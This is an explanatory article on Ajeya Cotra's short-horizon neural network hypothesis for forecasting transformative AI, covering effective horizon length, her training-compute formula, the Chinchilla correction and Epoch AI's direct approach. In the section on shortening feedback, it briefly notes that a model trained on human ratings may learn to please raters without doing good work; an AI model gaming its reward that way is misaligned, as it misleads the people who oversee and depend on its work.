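# The short-horizon neural network hypothesis: could a generic AI model be cheaply fine-tuned into any valuable job?

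## What does the short-horizon hypothesis claim?

The short-horizon neural network hypothesis claims that nearly all the cost of building AI powerful enough to transform the world economy would come from training one large, general-purpose model on tasks with quick feedback, chiefly predicting what comes next in a stream of text or other data. A little further training would then fit the model to almost any job. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) as one of six ways to estimate how much computing power transformative AI ("TAI") might require, and gave it a weight of 20%. She was working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how soon such AI might arrive.

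If the hypothesis is right, the expensive training happens only once, and its cost is spread across every occupation. Otherwise, a model that runs construction projects and one that manages a sales team may each need long, expensive training of their own, however good the general-purpose model they are built on.

### From internet text to a customer-service agent

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through a very long series of simple calculations. The calculations depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large network has billions of them. The parameters start out random, so at first the outputs are useless. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a 2021 summary of Cotra's work for lay readers, gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs in photographs. The developer feeds in a million labelled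 pictures, and after each one a training algorithm nudges the parameters towards values that would have made the right label more likely. After enough pictures, the network labels new ones correctly too.

The computation used in a training run is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The total rises with the number of examples and with the size of the network, since a bigger network does more arithmetic on every example.

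Cotra illustrated how this might produce something useful with the ordinary example of a company that wants to automate its customer-service calls. The company starts by training a network to predict each next word in a large, generic collection of internet text. This first and broadest stage is called pre-training. It needs no human labels, because each prediction can be corrected immediately against the actual next word. The result is a generic model that can write grammatical and superficially sensible English in many contexts but hasn't been trained for any particular job.

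The next step is fine-tuning, in which the same network is trained further on narrower material. In this case, it is trained on transcripts of recorded customer-service calls to predict the human representative's replies. The procedure is much the same as before, but the parameters already encode a great deal about English, so the transcripts only have to shift them towards the way representatives handle complaints and refunds.

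The company can now use the model to answer phone calls. Software transcribes the caller's words as they arrive, the model predicts a reply, and a speech program reads the reply aloud. In Cotra's sketch, a human may be able to step in when a call goes badly.

Once the model is handling calls, the company can improve it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and a training algorithm adjusts it according to a score. Customers or supervisors rate the quality of service. Since human ratings are slow to collect, the company trains another network, called a reward model, to predict the rating a person would give, and uses those predictions as the score. Developers now use the term "post-training" for everything that follows pre-training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

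Cotra guessed that learning to produce idiomatic English that makes vague sense in context would be a significant fraction of the work of training the whole model. That learning would be just as useful for a model working as a travel agent or a tutor. She also thought that the right reply to a caller often depends only on what the caller has just said, so the model seldom has to look ahead to the end of the call.

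Customer service fits the hypothesis better than many jobs do, because calls last minutes, companies have large numbers of recordings, and customers can say immediately whether they are satisfied. Programming has some of the same advantages, and AI products for it already existed by July 2020. The makers of TabNine, a service that completes lines of code as a programmer types, had fine-tuned GPT-2, an openly available language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on around 2 million files from the code-hosting site GitHub. Cotra expected that reinforcement learning could improve such models further, using quick feedback on whether the code runs, whether it passes its tests, and what a reviewer thinks of it.

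### Effective horizon length

The "horizon" is the wait for feedback. Effective horizon length is roughly how much data a model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change to it helped or hurt. Cotra measures it in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. The research organisation Epoch AI includes her example for language in its 2022 guide to the report. People read about three or four words a second, so a language model gets through one subjective second whenever it processes three or four words, even if the hardware processes a thousand such batches in a real second.

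If a model's only task is to predict the next word, slightly changing one parameter makes the very next prediction a little better or worse, so the effective horizon is about one subjective second. If the model instead runs a year-long project, such as opening a factory, and gets feedback only at the end, the developer has to run it through a whole subjective year of decisions, or about 32 million subjective seconds, to find out whether the same change helped. That year yields one data point, just as the single word did. If a network of a given size needs a given number of data points, training it on year-long projects takes tens of millions of times as much computation as training it on words.

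Many horizon lengths fall in between. Speaking to the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021, Cotra mentioned a ten-minute game of StarCraft that ends in a win or a loss, and an hour spent on a hard math problem before checking the answer in the back of the textbook. Her most extreme example was an animal that lives for some years and gets a single result at the end, which is whether it reproduced.

The same task can have a short or a long horizon, depending on how often the model is scored. In the same conversation with Filan, she used the example of making coffee: walk to the kitchen, put on the pot, wait for it to boil, pour. A model that gets a score only when there is coffee in the cup has a longer horizon than one that gets a score for each step in the right direction. Karnofsky uses the example of essays. A developer might train a model on a million attempts at reading a half-finished essay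 and adding one good sentence. Used repeatedly, that model could write a long essay, without the developer having to run a million attempts at whole essays. It is much less clear whether the hardest and most valuable work can also be broken up this way, and Karnofsky reports that the technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious.

### The report and its six hypotheses

Cotra wanted to estimate when an AI project might be able to afford the computation to train a "transformative model", a single model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Her measure was a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, which would have the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of about every 25. She told Filan that the model could have gaps and be somewhat less capable than a human overall,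 provided that it could automate a wide variety of tasks.

The single model was a simplification that made the calculation possible, and Cotra did not predict that AI would develop that way. A collection of specialised models might have the same effect sooner, and a shortage of training data might delay it even if the computation was affordable. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the September 2020 post that announced the work, she wrote that her estimates were "very much in flux" and that her conclusions did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

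Her method starts from the human brain, the only available proof that general intelligence is possible, and uses biology to guess how much computation a comparable machine would take to produce. Several comparisons are possible, and they give very different answers. The table lists her six hypotheses, from the least computation to the most, with the weights from the third part of her report, though Epoch AI's guide lists 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one.

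| Hypothesis | What training a transformative model would involve | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much computation as a human brain performs while growing to adulthood, with a large allowance for the inefficiency of current methods | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | A network on the scale of the human brain, with an effective horizon between 1 subjective second and about 17 subjective minutes | 20% |
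| Genome | A network that does as much computation as a brain but has only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a horizon of 1 to 32 subjective years | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | A network on the scale of the human brain, with a horizon between 17 subjective minutes and about 12 subjective days | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | A network on the scale of the human brain, with a horizon between 12 subjective days and about 32 subjective years | 15% |
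| Evolution | About as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons appeared | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than any of the six hypotheses predicts | 10% |

Each weight is a probability that the minimum computation needed to produce a transformative model with 2020 methods is roughly the amount given by that hypothesis. The three neural-network hypotheses use the same network and data assumptions and differ only in the horizon. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

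The weights are judgements, and she told Filan that assigning them was "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". When she tried giving all six hypotheses equal weight, the median date stayed about the same, but the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years changed a good deal.

### Three claims in one

Discussions of short-horizon training tend to run together three claims of very different strength.

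The weakest claim is that networks trained with quick feedback can do some valuable work. Cotra thought they could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable labour done in 2020, and guessed that this held whether one counts hours, wages or value added. Her examples included customer service, routine coding, telemarketing, the scheduling and booking that personal assistants do, hunting down citations, and repetitive but fiddly factory work such as tying knots. All of this work comes in short, fairly repetitive chunks for which a developer can specify either training examples or a training environment. She claimed only that a large enough model with a realistic amount of data would succeed, not that every one of these systems would be profitable to build. The claim also doesn't require a generic model. It would still be true if a company had to train a separate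 network from scratch for each line of work, at ruinous expense.

A much stronger claim is that a generic model needs little extra training to do almost any job. Cotra describes this as the view that learning to predict what comes next accounts for "almost all of the difficulty and expense" of training most practically valuable behaviour. On her account, prediction forces the model to learn useful concepts, which carry over to other skills and let it reach human level at them "with very little additional fine-tuning". She attributed a version of the view to several researchers she had spoken to, who found it plausible that learning to predict would account for most of the cost. Karnofsky reports that some of the technical reviewers similarly believed the most important tasks, and perhaps all tasks, would be at the cheap end of the range of training costs. Cotra is a little more cautious,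 writing of "a wide variety of downstream skills" rather than almost any job. She also puts no figure on "very little", so two people could accept her statement and still disagree about how much the fine-tuning would cost.

The hypothesis also claims that such a model would be transformative, which cheap fine-tuning does not guarantee. Cotra argued that to make the economy grow ten times faster, a model would have to take over a wide range of jobs almost immediately, or do the hardest parts of science and engineering well enough to speed up research by much more than a factor of ten. Both seemed to her to require learning unfamiliar things on the job about as efficiently as a person does. A generic model that needs new transcripts and retraining for every new duty might be a very profitable product without being transformative.

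The 20% in the table applies to this last claim, or more exactly to the claim that short-horizon training would be enough to produce a transformative model. Cheap fine-tuning is one way this could turn out to be true, but Cotra allowed for others. A model might transform the economy without being able to plan over long periods, or developers might find substitutes for slow feedback, such as having experts score each step of a long task as the model takes it. So an experiment in which a generic model learns a new skill from a few hundred examples makes the hypothesis more credible without settling it, and a profitable customer-service bot is hardly evidence either way.

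The rival view holds that the most important skills must come from long experience, which is scarce and expensive. In Cotra's version, a non-trivial share of the training data, perhaps 1% or 10%, must consist of long-horizon behaviour, above all learning a complex new skill over months or years. Evolution may have had to select for that ability across whole lifetimes. Even a small share of such data takes up most of the training budget. If one data point in a hundred takes a subjective year, the average horizon is more than three and a half days, far outside the short band. To keep the average below 17 minutes, fewer than about one data point in 30,000 could be a year long. On this view, the generic model is relatively cheap, but training it for particular work remains expensive because there is no quick way to tell whether a year's work was any good.

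Cotra began her investigation more sympathetic to the rival view and finished it "very uncertain", with more weight on the medium horizon than on any other. She told Filan that an experiment with a puzzle game such as *Baba Is You* might shift her view. Each level would take a good human player an hour and give no score until it was solved. Researchers would train a model on these levels and compare the computation used with what an hour-long horizon would predict. She expected producing enough levels to be the hardest part. If training took much less computation than predicted, she would put a lot more weight on short horizons. At the time of that conversation, she said, nobody had studied effective horizon length directly.

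## How much computing would such a model take to train?

Cotra's central estimate for training a short-horizon transformative model with 2020 methods is around 10³¹ FLOP. That is roughly 30 million times the 3 × 10²³ or so FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its flagship language model of 2020. If the model had to learn from projects that each last a year, the estimate would be nearer 10³⁸ FLOP. Both estimates come from the same multiplication, and they differ because of the length of the horizon.

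### The formula

Cotra writes the cost of training as

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs in one subjective second. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds that go into one data point. K·P^α is the number of data points required to train a network with P parameters. The formula multiplies these three quantities to get the total number of operations in training.

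Cotra based F on the human brain, which in her central estimate does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. She set F ten times higher, at 10¹⁶, to allow for network designs in 2020 being less sophisticated than the brain.

Cotra derived P, the number of parameters, from F, the number of operations the model performs per second. Each time an ordinary neural network runs, turning one input into one output, it uses each parameter in a fairly constant number of operations, about 1 to 100. The connections in a human brain each fire about 0.1 to 2 times a second. Keeping up with a human reader would take a few runs a second, and matching a fighter pilot's reactions would take about ten. Cotra concluded that 0.1 to 10 runs a second would be enough for a transformative model. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, so a network with an F of 10¹⁶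 would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She expected developers to aim for fewer parameters, since each one adds to the data needed, and settled on about 30 operations per parameter per second. That gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has connections and nearly 2,000 times as many as GPT-3 had.

The exponent α describes how fast the amount of training data needed grows with the size of the network. If α is 1, doubling the network's size doubles the data needed. At Cotra's central value of 0.8, it raises the data needed by about 74%. She based this value partly on learning theory and partly on experiments with existing models, especially measurements that OpenAI researchers published in 2020.

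K sets the overall level. A value of 1,700 appears in Cotra's worked example of a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one subjective hour and a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ operations per subjective second. The answer was 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $200 million at her 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. (The printed sum has 10¹¹ where the number of parameters should be, but the answer is the right one for 3 billion.)

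With the same K and α, a network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 650 trillion data points, or roughly two per parameter.

A higher estimate of the brain's computing power, F, means that each second of training takes more computing. It also implies a larger network, which needs more data. If F is ten times too low, the estimate of the computing needed for training is about 60 times too low.

### From one second to one year

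The table gives the formula's results for a one-second horizon and for the middle of each of Cotra's three ranges. The last two columns list the medians that she and Epoch AI published.

| Horizon | Formula, with central values | Median in Cotra's report | Median in Epoch AI's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 subjective second | 6.5 × 10³⁰ | none given | none given |
| 32 seconds (middle of the short range) | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ | 10³² |
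| 32,000 seconds, or about 9 hours (medium) | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| 3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about a year (long) | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ | 10³⁷ |

A misprint in Cotra's text affects the last row. She puts the start of the long range at 8.8 subjective hours, which is the middle of the medium range. She also writes that each of the three ranges covers a factor of 1,000 and that the long one has a median of about a year. Both statements are true only if the long range starts at a million seconds, or about 12 days, as it does in Epoch AI's guide.

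The published medians differ from the formula and from each other, apparently in part because of rounding. The middle horizons are a factor of 1,000 apart, so the medians should be too. A medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ therefore implies 3 × 10³¹ for short horizons and 3 × 10³⁷ for long ones. Both figures are about halfway between two powers of ten on a logarithmic scale. Cotra may have rounded the short figure down and the long one up, and Epoch AI may have done the opposite.

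That would still leave the formula about seven times too high in every row, probably because Cotra gave F, P, K and α a probability distribution each and combined the distributions instead of multiplying central values. A reader commenting on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) quotes the report's median data requirement as 22 trillion data points, about 30 times fewer than the central values give. With a 32-second horizon, training on 22 trillion data points takes 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is close to Cotra's 10³¹. But the same number gives medium and long figures well below her medians, so the smaller data requirement can't be the whole explanation. The discrepancy doesn't change the argument much, because a factor of 20 is small in an estimate whose range for the number of parameters alone spans a factor of 10,000.

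In this debate, "cheap" means cheap compared with the other hypotheses. Even the short-horizon figure was far beyond any budget in 2020. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, 10³¹ FLOP would have cost $100 trillion, more than the world economy produced that year. In 2022, Cotra decided that she had underestimated how much computing a dollar could buy in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, which lowers the cost to a little over $10 trillion.

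The formula also leaves out how long training would take. A model that learned from year-long projects at human speed would take far too long to train, so Cotra expected developers to run it thousands of times a second. People can't keep up with that speed, so they could take part in only a tiny proportion of the training, and simulations would have to supply the rest.

### Jobs that mix horizons

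Most real tasks combine several horizons. A StarCraft player uses reflexes all the time, tactics several times a game, and strategy over the game as a whole. A model that writes novels has to get the grammar right within a sentence and keep the characters consistent over hundreds of pages. For such tasks, H in the formula is an average over all the data points.

Cotra had come across three views of that average. One, which underlies the short-horizon hypothesis, is that prediction takes up most of the training compute and H stays close to one second. This could happen because skills learned on short tasks transfer very well to longer ones, or because a model that is excellent at the short parts of a job only needs to be mediocre at the long parts.

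On the rival view, some fraction p of the data must have a long horizon L, so the average horizon H is at least p × L. If p is 10% and L is one year, H is more than a month and the formula gives 2 × 10³⁷ FLOP. Spreading the data evenly over different timescales also makes the average long. If a tenth of the data points last one second, a tenth last ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds, the average is about three and a half years.

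Short data points may not account for most of the computation, even if year-long ones are rare enough to keep the average horizon in Cotra's short range. A year is about 32 million seconds, so if one data point in 32 million lasts a year and the others last a second, the year-long ones use half of the computation, though the average horizon is only two seconds. To limit them to a tenth of the computation, a developer could include no more than one in about 280 million. Out of 650 trillion data points, that would still allow more than 2 million year-long trials, so the claim that short training uses nearly all of the computation is compatible with a good deal of long experience.

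Cotra's remaining possibility is a compromise, in which skills learned on short tasks transfer to longer ones, but only partly. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on. She took timescales from one second to a billion seconds. If there are ten of them, each ten times longer than the one before, and everything left at the end goes to the longest, the average horizon in seconds is

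H = q × (1 + r + r² + … + r⁸) + r⁹, where r = 10 × (1 − q)

Each timescale is ten times as long as the previous one but has only (1 − q) times as many data points, so its contribution to the average is r times as large. When q is 0.8, r is 2, and the sum is 0.8 × 511 + 512, or about 921 seconds. When q is 0.2, r is 8, and the sum is about 138 million seconds. These match Cotra's published figures of 15 minutes and 4.4 years. The same sum gives the other rows of the table.

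| q | Share of data points at the longest timescale | Average horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years | Long |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days | Long |
| 0.7 | 2 in 100,000 | 7.4 hours | Medium |
| 0.8 | 5 in 10 million | 15 minutes | Short |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds | Short |

A fairly small disagreement about how well skills transfer is thus enough to move someone from the long-horizon hypothesis to the short one. At a q of 0.8, just inside the short range, the longest data points still use more than half of the computation, although they make up only about one in 2 million of the data points. At 0.9, all ten timescales use roughly the same amount of computation. q has to be about 0.99 for one-second data to account for 90% of the total.

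*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an online essay about Cotra's method, proposes estimating the compute for each phase of training separately instead of using a single average horizon. Pre-training a language model would have a horizon of one, and reinforcement learning from human ratings would have a longer one. The idea is untested in the essay, but it matches how developers train models. It also removes an assumption that raises the compute estimate for long-horizon training. In Cotra's formula, the number of data points depends on the size of the whole network, as if every phase had to set all of the parameters from scratch. A pre-trained model might need far fewer long data points, and experiments can measure how many.

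### The GPT-N estimate

By 2022, Cotra thought that the simplest form of the short-horizon hypothesis should have its own estimate. Her original short range ran from 1 to 1,000 seconds, with equal weight on each factor of ten, so only a third of the weight was below ten seconds. A plain language model has a horizon of about one second.

She called the new estimate GPT-N, after OpenAI's series of models. It estimates the computation needed to scale up a language model to roughly the size of a human brain. If H is one second, the formula gives 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Dividing Cotra's own short-horizon median by 32 gives about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

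Cotra thought that developers would most likely train GPT-N further with reinforcement learning, but with many orders of magnitude less data than in the original run. This is very close to the claim that a generic model needs only a little fine-tuning. By then, she had also lowered her bar for a transformative model. She reasoned that a model that could automate most AI research might not need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person does. The need for this ability had been her main reason for expecting long horizons.

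### Ruling out what companies could already afford

The distributions behind these medians are wide, and the low end of the short-horizon distribution includes amounts of computation that a company could easily have bought in 2020. Cotra thought those amounts were unlikely to be enough. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system, with about 10²³ FLOP, at a cost of around $1 million. If a similar sum could have produced a transformative model, she would have expected some company to have already built one, or at least models with a massive economic impact.

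Cotra therefore set the probability of anything below 10²³ FLOP to zero and left probabilities above 10²⁷ unchanged. Between the two she used a sliding scale, so 10²⁵ kept about half of its original probability. This removed around 10% of the short-horizon distribution and about 30% of the lifetime one, but less than 5% of any other. She counted the loss against each hypothesis when she chose its weight.

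The correction hardly changes the short-horizon median. If the lowest tenth of a distribution is removed, the new median is at about the 55th percentile of the old one. The correction doesn't affect the figures for GPT-N, since even the lower one is hundreds of times above 10²⁷.

The argument assumes that companies would have noticed the opportunity and paid for it. That seems reasonable for a $1 million training run. The assumption is weaker near the top of the sliding scale, where a run would have cost billions of dollars at Cotra's prices. She discounted those amounts of computing much less.

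### The Chinchilla correction

In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind published evidence that α should be higher. To learn how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more data, they trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They concluded that a network twice the size should get twice the data, which makes α equal to 1 in Cotra's formula.

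To test the prediction, the researchers trained a model called Chinchilla with as much computation as they had used for their earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion parameters and was trained on four times as much data. It did better than Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* asked what this meant for Cotra's report. In the comments, Jacob Hilton calculated that a transformative model 100,000 times larger than existing ones would need ten times as much computation as Cotra had estimated, because 100,000 to the power of 0.2 is ten. He thought this would move the forecast a few years later for anyone who relied on the neural-network hypotheses.

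Hilton's factor accounts only for the change in the exponent. The Chinchilla results also imply a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, so a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. That is about ten times the 650 trillion data points that Cotra's central values give, and nearly 300 times the 22 trillion that her reader quoted. If each token counts as one data point, the formula's figure for GPT-N rises to about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

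Finding that much text would also be a problem. The same reader cited an estimate that only about 3.2 trillion tokens of public text were available. Developers have since trained models on several times as much, and they can add audio, video and other data, but 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens is nearly 2,000 times the estimate.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, objected that a better way to train models should bring the date of transformative AI forward, because developers could now reach any given level of performance with less computation. nostalgebraist agreed about the real date, but explained that Cotra's estimate moves later because it fixes the size of the network by comparison with the brain. The estimate is "always waiting for its 'sufficiently expensive model'", however capable smaller models become. After checking the report, nostalgebraist also found that Cotra's distribution for α was broad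 and already gave substantial weight to values of 1 and above, so the news mattered less than it had first appeared.

The model would take less computing to train if it didn't have to be as big as a brain. A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update* argued that animals can't easily get more data, because they would have to live longer or take in more every second. They may have evolved larger brains to compensate than they would need if data were plentiful. If so, a much smaller network could match a person, given enough data. Under the Chinchilla rule, a network a tenth of the size needs a tenth of the data and about a tenth of the computing per data point, so training it takes about a hundredth of the computing.

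Other readers disagreed. One replied that a larger network learns more from the same new data, and that this is the kind of intelligence that matters most. Another pointed out that brains aren't blank at birth. If evolution counts as part of their training, they have had an enormous amount of data and size was the real constraint, so the comparison points towards a larger network. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure which effect is stronger, so P is as open to question as the horizon.

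### Epoch AI's direct approach

Epoch AI has also developed a "direct approach" that doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain. *Now this is forecasting*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the approach predicts performance from scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's computation and its prediction error. Cotra's method is indirect because it uses the brain as a stand-in for performance.

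In the direct approach, a model's prediction error has two parts. Some of it is unavoidable, because nobody can be certain of a writer's next word. The rest, called the excess, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Suppose a perfect judge reads a text one word at a time to work out whether a person or the model wrote it. If the model wrote it, each word adds a little evidence, and the average amount per word depends on the excess.

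Suppose the excess is 0.1 per word, in natural logarithms. The judge will be confident at odds of 100 to 1 after about 46 words, because the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. For the model to pass as human over a 10,000-word research paper, the excess has to fall to about 0.00046 per word. A scaling law then gives the computation needed to reduce it that far.

Under the direct approach, the computation needed rises much faster with length than in Cotra's formula, where doubling the horizon doubles it. To imitate a text twice as long, a model has to halve its excess error. If that error is inversely proportional to computation raised to the power of 0.15, for example, halving it takes about 100 times as much computation. The model trains only on predicting the next word, so the direct approach estimates the computation needed to learn long tasks entirely through short-horizon training,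 without fine-tuning on long tasks.

That estimate is best read as an upper limit, because real judges are much less perceptive than a perfect judge and a model can write a useful research paper without passing for a human author. One advantage of the method is that more efficient training lowers its estimate, whereas the Chinchilla result raised Cotra's.

The estimate's main weakness is that it extends scaling laws far beyond the range in which anyone has tested them. As the error above the unavoidable minimum shrinks towards zero, even a small mistake about that minimum can change the estimate by orders of magnitude. The model also needs text that records how people do the work. A published paper contains the results of a biology experiment, but it leaves out most of the thinking and failed attempts that led to them.

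## Why might short training tasks be enough, and why might they not?

People can learn a new skill from remarkably little experience, and neural networks usually can't. The argument for long horizons that Cotra made in 2020 starts from this difference and has five steps:

1. To transform the economy on its own, a model must learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a person does.
2. Gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, learns far less efficiently than people do, and researchers are unlikely to write a replacement that closes the gap.
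3. Developers will therefore have to train the model to be a good learner, a process called meta-learning.
4. Natural selection made animals good learners over a great many generations, each lasting months or years.
5. Each example in a meta-learning run may therefore have to last months or years as well.

The last step follows from the definition of effective horizon length. If a small change is supposed to make a model better at mastering a trade over six months, finding out whether it worked may take six months of experience. Cotra used evolution here only to guess the length of each example, whereas her evolution hypothesis uses it to guess the total amount of computing.

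She also sketched two forms this training might take. In one, many copies of a model would compete and cooperate in a rich simulated world for several subjective years at a time, and the training algorithm would favour whatever behaviour earned the most reward. Having to outwit and win over other intelligent agents might push the model towards general intelligence, as it may have done for our ancestors. OpenAI had tried something similar on a very small scale, where teams played hide-and-seek in a simple simulation and developed strategies that nobody had taught them. In the other, a model could do ordinary work with very rare feedback. It might spend a few subjective years, perhaps a few hours of real time, writing a novel or trying to prove a theorem before a person judged the result.

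### Does a transformative model have to learn like a person?

Cotra's threshold was a tenfold rise in economic growth. Fast learning seemed essential to reaching it, because there would be little time to collect data and retrain a model for one occupation after another. A model that sped up science instead would have to master unfamiliar ideas with very little human help, because human researchers couldn't keep up with it.

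Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), came to a similar view from experience. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show by doing tasks such as tidying up transcripts and picking out clips to post. These tasks are short and self-contained, and their inputs and outputs are text, so they ought to suit a model with short-horizon training. But he found it hard to get humanlike work out of the models, and he blamed their inability to keep learning on the job. This is only one person's experience with the models of 2025, but it suggests that on-the-job learning can matter even when the job consists of short tasks.

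However, a developer can make up for slow learning by copying the trained model. If a model needs a thousand times as much practice as a person to learn a skill, but a million copies use it, the practice per worker is a thousandth of what people need. This works well for skills that many employers want, such as bookkeeping, but badly for knowledge that only a few people need or that hardly anyone has yet, such as the habits of one particular firm or the methods of a new branch of science. The case that a model must learn like a person is therefore much stronger for a model that replaces any worker anywhere than for one that does a few very valuable jobs.

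### Are neural networks really such slow learners?

A professional StarCraft player trains for a few years, while DeepMind's AlphaStar played for about 400,000 subjective years. OpenAI's system for the team game Dota played for 7,000. GPT-3 read 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years, but Cotra still considered it much less useful than a person for virtually any job involving language.

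Cotra suggested that people learn faster because they can reason about what an experience means. A StarCraft player who loses to an early attack can work out that they should have sent a scout, and change only that habit. Gradient descent instead applies the same simple rule to every example.

But an adult who takes up StarCraft already knows a great deal about the world. Readers of Cotra's 2022 update on her views argued about how much of the gap this explains. One estimated that a person takes in about a million bits of sensory data a second, or 10¹⁵ bits in 30 years. If each token carries 20 bits, which another reader suggested as an upper limit, all of GPT-3's training text comes to 6 × 10¹² bits. By that count, a 30-year-old has taken in more than 100 times as much data as GPT-3.

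Counting bits of data probably overstates how efficiently the network learns compared with a person, because so much of what people see is repetitive. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two and still became a successful author. One reader took this as a sign that sensory data can explain only part of the difference. It's hard to say how large the remaining gap is. A fair test would compare an adult with a network that has already had broad training. This matters for the short-horizon hypothesis because its supporters expect training on prediction to give a network the same kind of head start that childhood gives a person.

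### Does learning to learn take lifetimes?

Even if gradient descent is slow, developers may not need meta-learning, because they could write a better learning algorithm themselves. Cotra thought this unlikely, since researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically more efficient. That record is a reasonable guide to the next few years, but it doesn't rule out a better algorithm.

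The essay *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* rejects evolution as a model for how people will build AI. It instead compares the genome to computer code. In this comparison, human programmers write the learning algorithm, as evolution did, and a training run corresponds to a single lifetime. People have already written parts of learning systems that a network might otherwise have had to discover, such as procedures for searching through possible moves or replaying stored experiences. If programmers can write the rest, nobody has to train a model through thousands of simulated lifetimes.

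Efficient learning might also be a by-product of predicting text. The end of a long document is easier to predict for a reader who has picked up the new names, notation and ideas at the beginning. A network that learns from the earlier pages therefore predicts the next word better, even though each prediction has a horizon of about one second. Cotra knew that GPT-3 could pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, but she didn't consider this strong evidence of efficient learning, because most of the tasks would have taken a person less than a minute and required no real learning. For example, a model that translates a sentence after seeing two translated examples has already learned both languages during training and only has to identify the task.

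The step from the length of a generation to the length of a training example is the weakest part of the argument. Natural selection depends on whether an animal survives and reproduces, which takes a generation, but a developer can test a model after an hour. If learning for an hour uses the same abilities as learning for a year, such as memory, attention and reasoning, hour-long tests would be enough to improve both. But a year of learning may also depend on abilities that an hour-long test can't measure, such as knowing when to give up on a plan that has been failing for months.

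Animals provide some evidence that abilities carry over. Dogs can spend months learning to guide blind people, which their wild ancestors never did. People plan for results that will come long after they have had children, even though, as Cotra noted, natural selection had little chance to reward such planning directly. She called generation length a "naive" default and accepted that the true horizon might be much shorter.

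The limited success of meta-learning up to 2020 doesn't settle the matter either. Cotra attributed it to models that were too small and training tasks that were too short. She estimated that a model that learns video games as fast as a person does would cost $200 million, which was also a lot to spend on an ability with little commercial value. The lack of such a model is therefore about what one would expect on the long-horizon view, but it's also compatible with researchers not having found the right method.

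### Ways to shorten the wait for feedback

Even if a job takes years, developers may not have to train on years of it. Cotra described six ways around the problem.

Short training tasks might be enough if developers train a model on human judgement instead of waiting for long-term results. Small children mostly seek immediate approval, but parents can use that approval to encourage habits that help much later, such as brushing teeth and doing homework. Similarly, experts can rate each of a model's actions by where it is likely to lead. Developers can also train the model to imitate experts. An experienced engineer's decisions reflect lessons from projects that failed years ago, so a model that copies those decisions benefits from the lessons without repeating the failures.

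Neither method necessarily needs much human data. It may take far fewer parameters to recognise good work than to produce it, just as most people can judge a meal they couldn't cook. If so, a few ratings are enough to train a small reward model, which can then score a huge number of attempts by the large model. Similarly, a small network could learn to tell expert behaviour from imitations, and its output could be used to train the larger network.

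But somebody has to know which actions lead to good results. Parents can reward toothbrushing because other people have already found out what happens to neglected teeth. Nobody has such knowledge about a truly new line of research. A model may also learn to please the raters without doing good work, and the more training it gets, the more mistakes in their judgement it can exploit.

Imitation has a different limit, because people record the products of long projects more often than the decisions behind them. *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* makes a related argument about the steady growth in the length of tasks models can complete. Much of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 came from scaling up pre-training, and the essay argues that a shortage of data on long tasks will hold back further progress. On this view, extending the past trend as if it had a single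 cause would be a mistake.

**Long decisions built from short steps.** Someone who sells a company can usually explain the decision as a series of smaller judgements. For example, the number of users is unlikely to grow, so the company isn't worth much more than the offer, so the offer is good. A developer could train a model on single steps, have it string many of them together to reach a decision, and then train it to produce the same decision directly. Repeating the process with the improved model could lead to still better decisions.

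DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in much this way. Given a position, its network produced a list of promising moves and an estimate of who was winning. A search program used that list to explore many continuations, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. DeepMind then trained the network to choose the move the search had found. This made the next search stronger, and DeepMind repeated the process.

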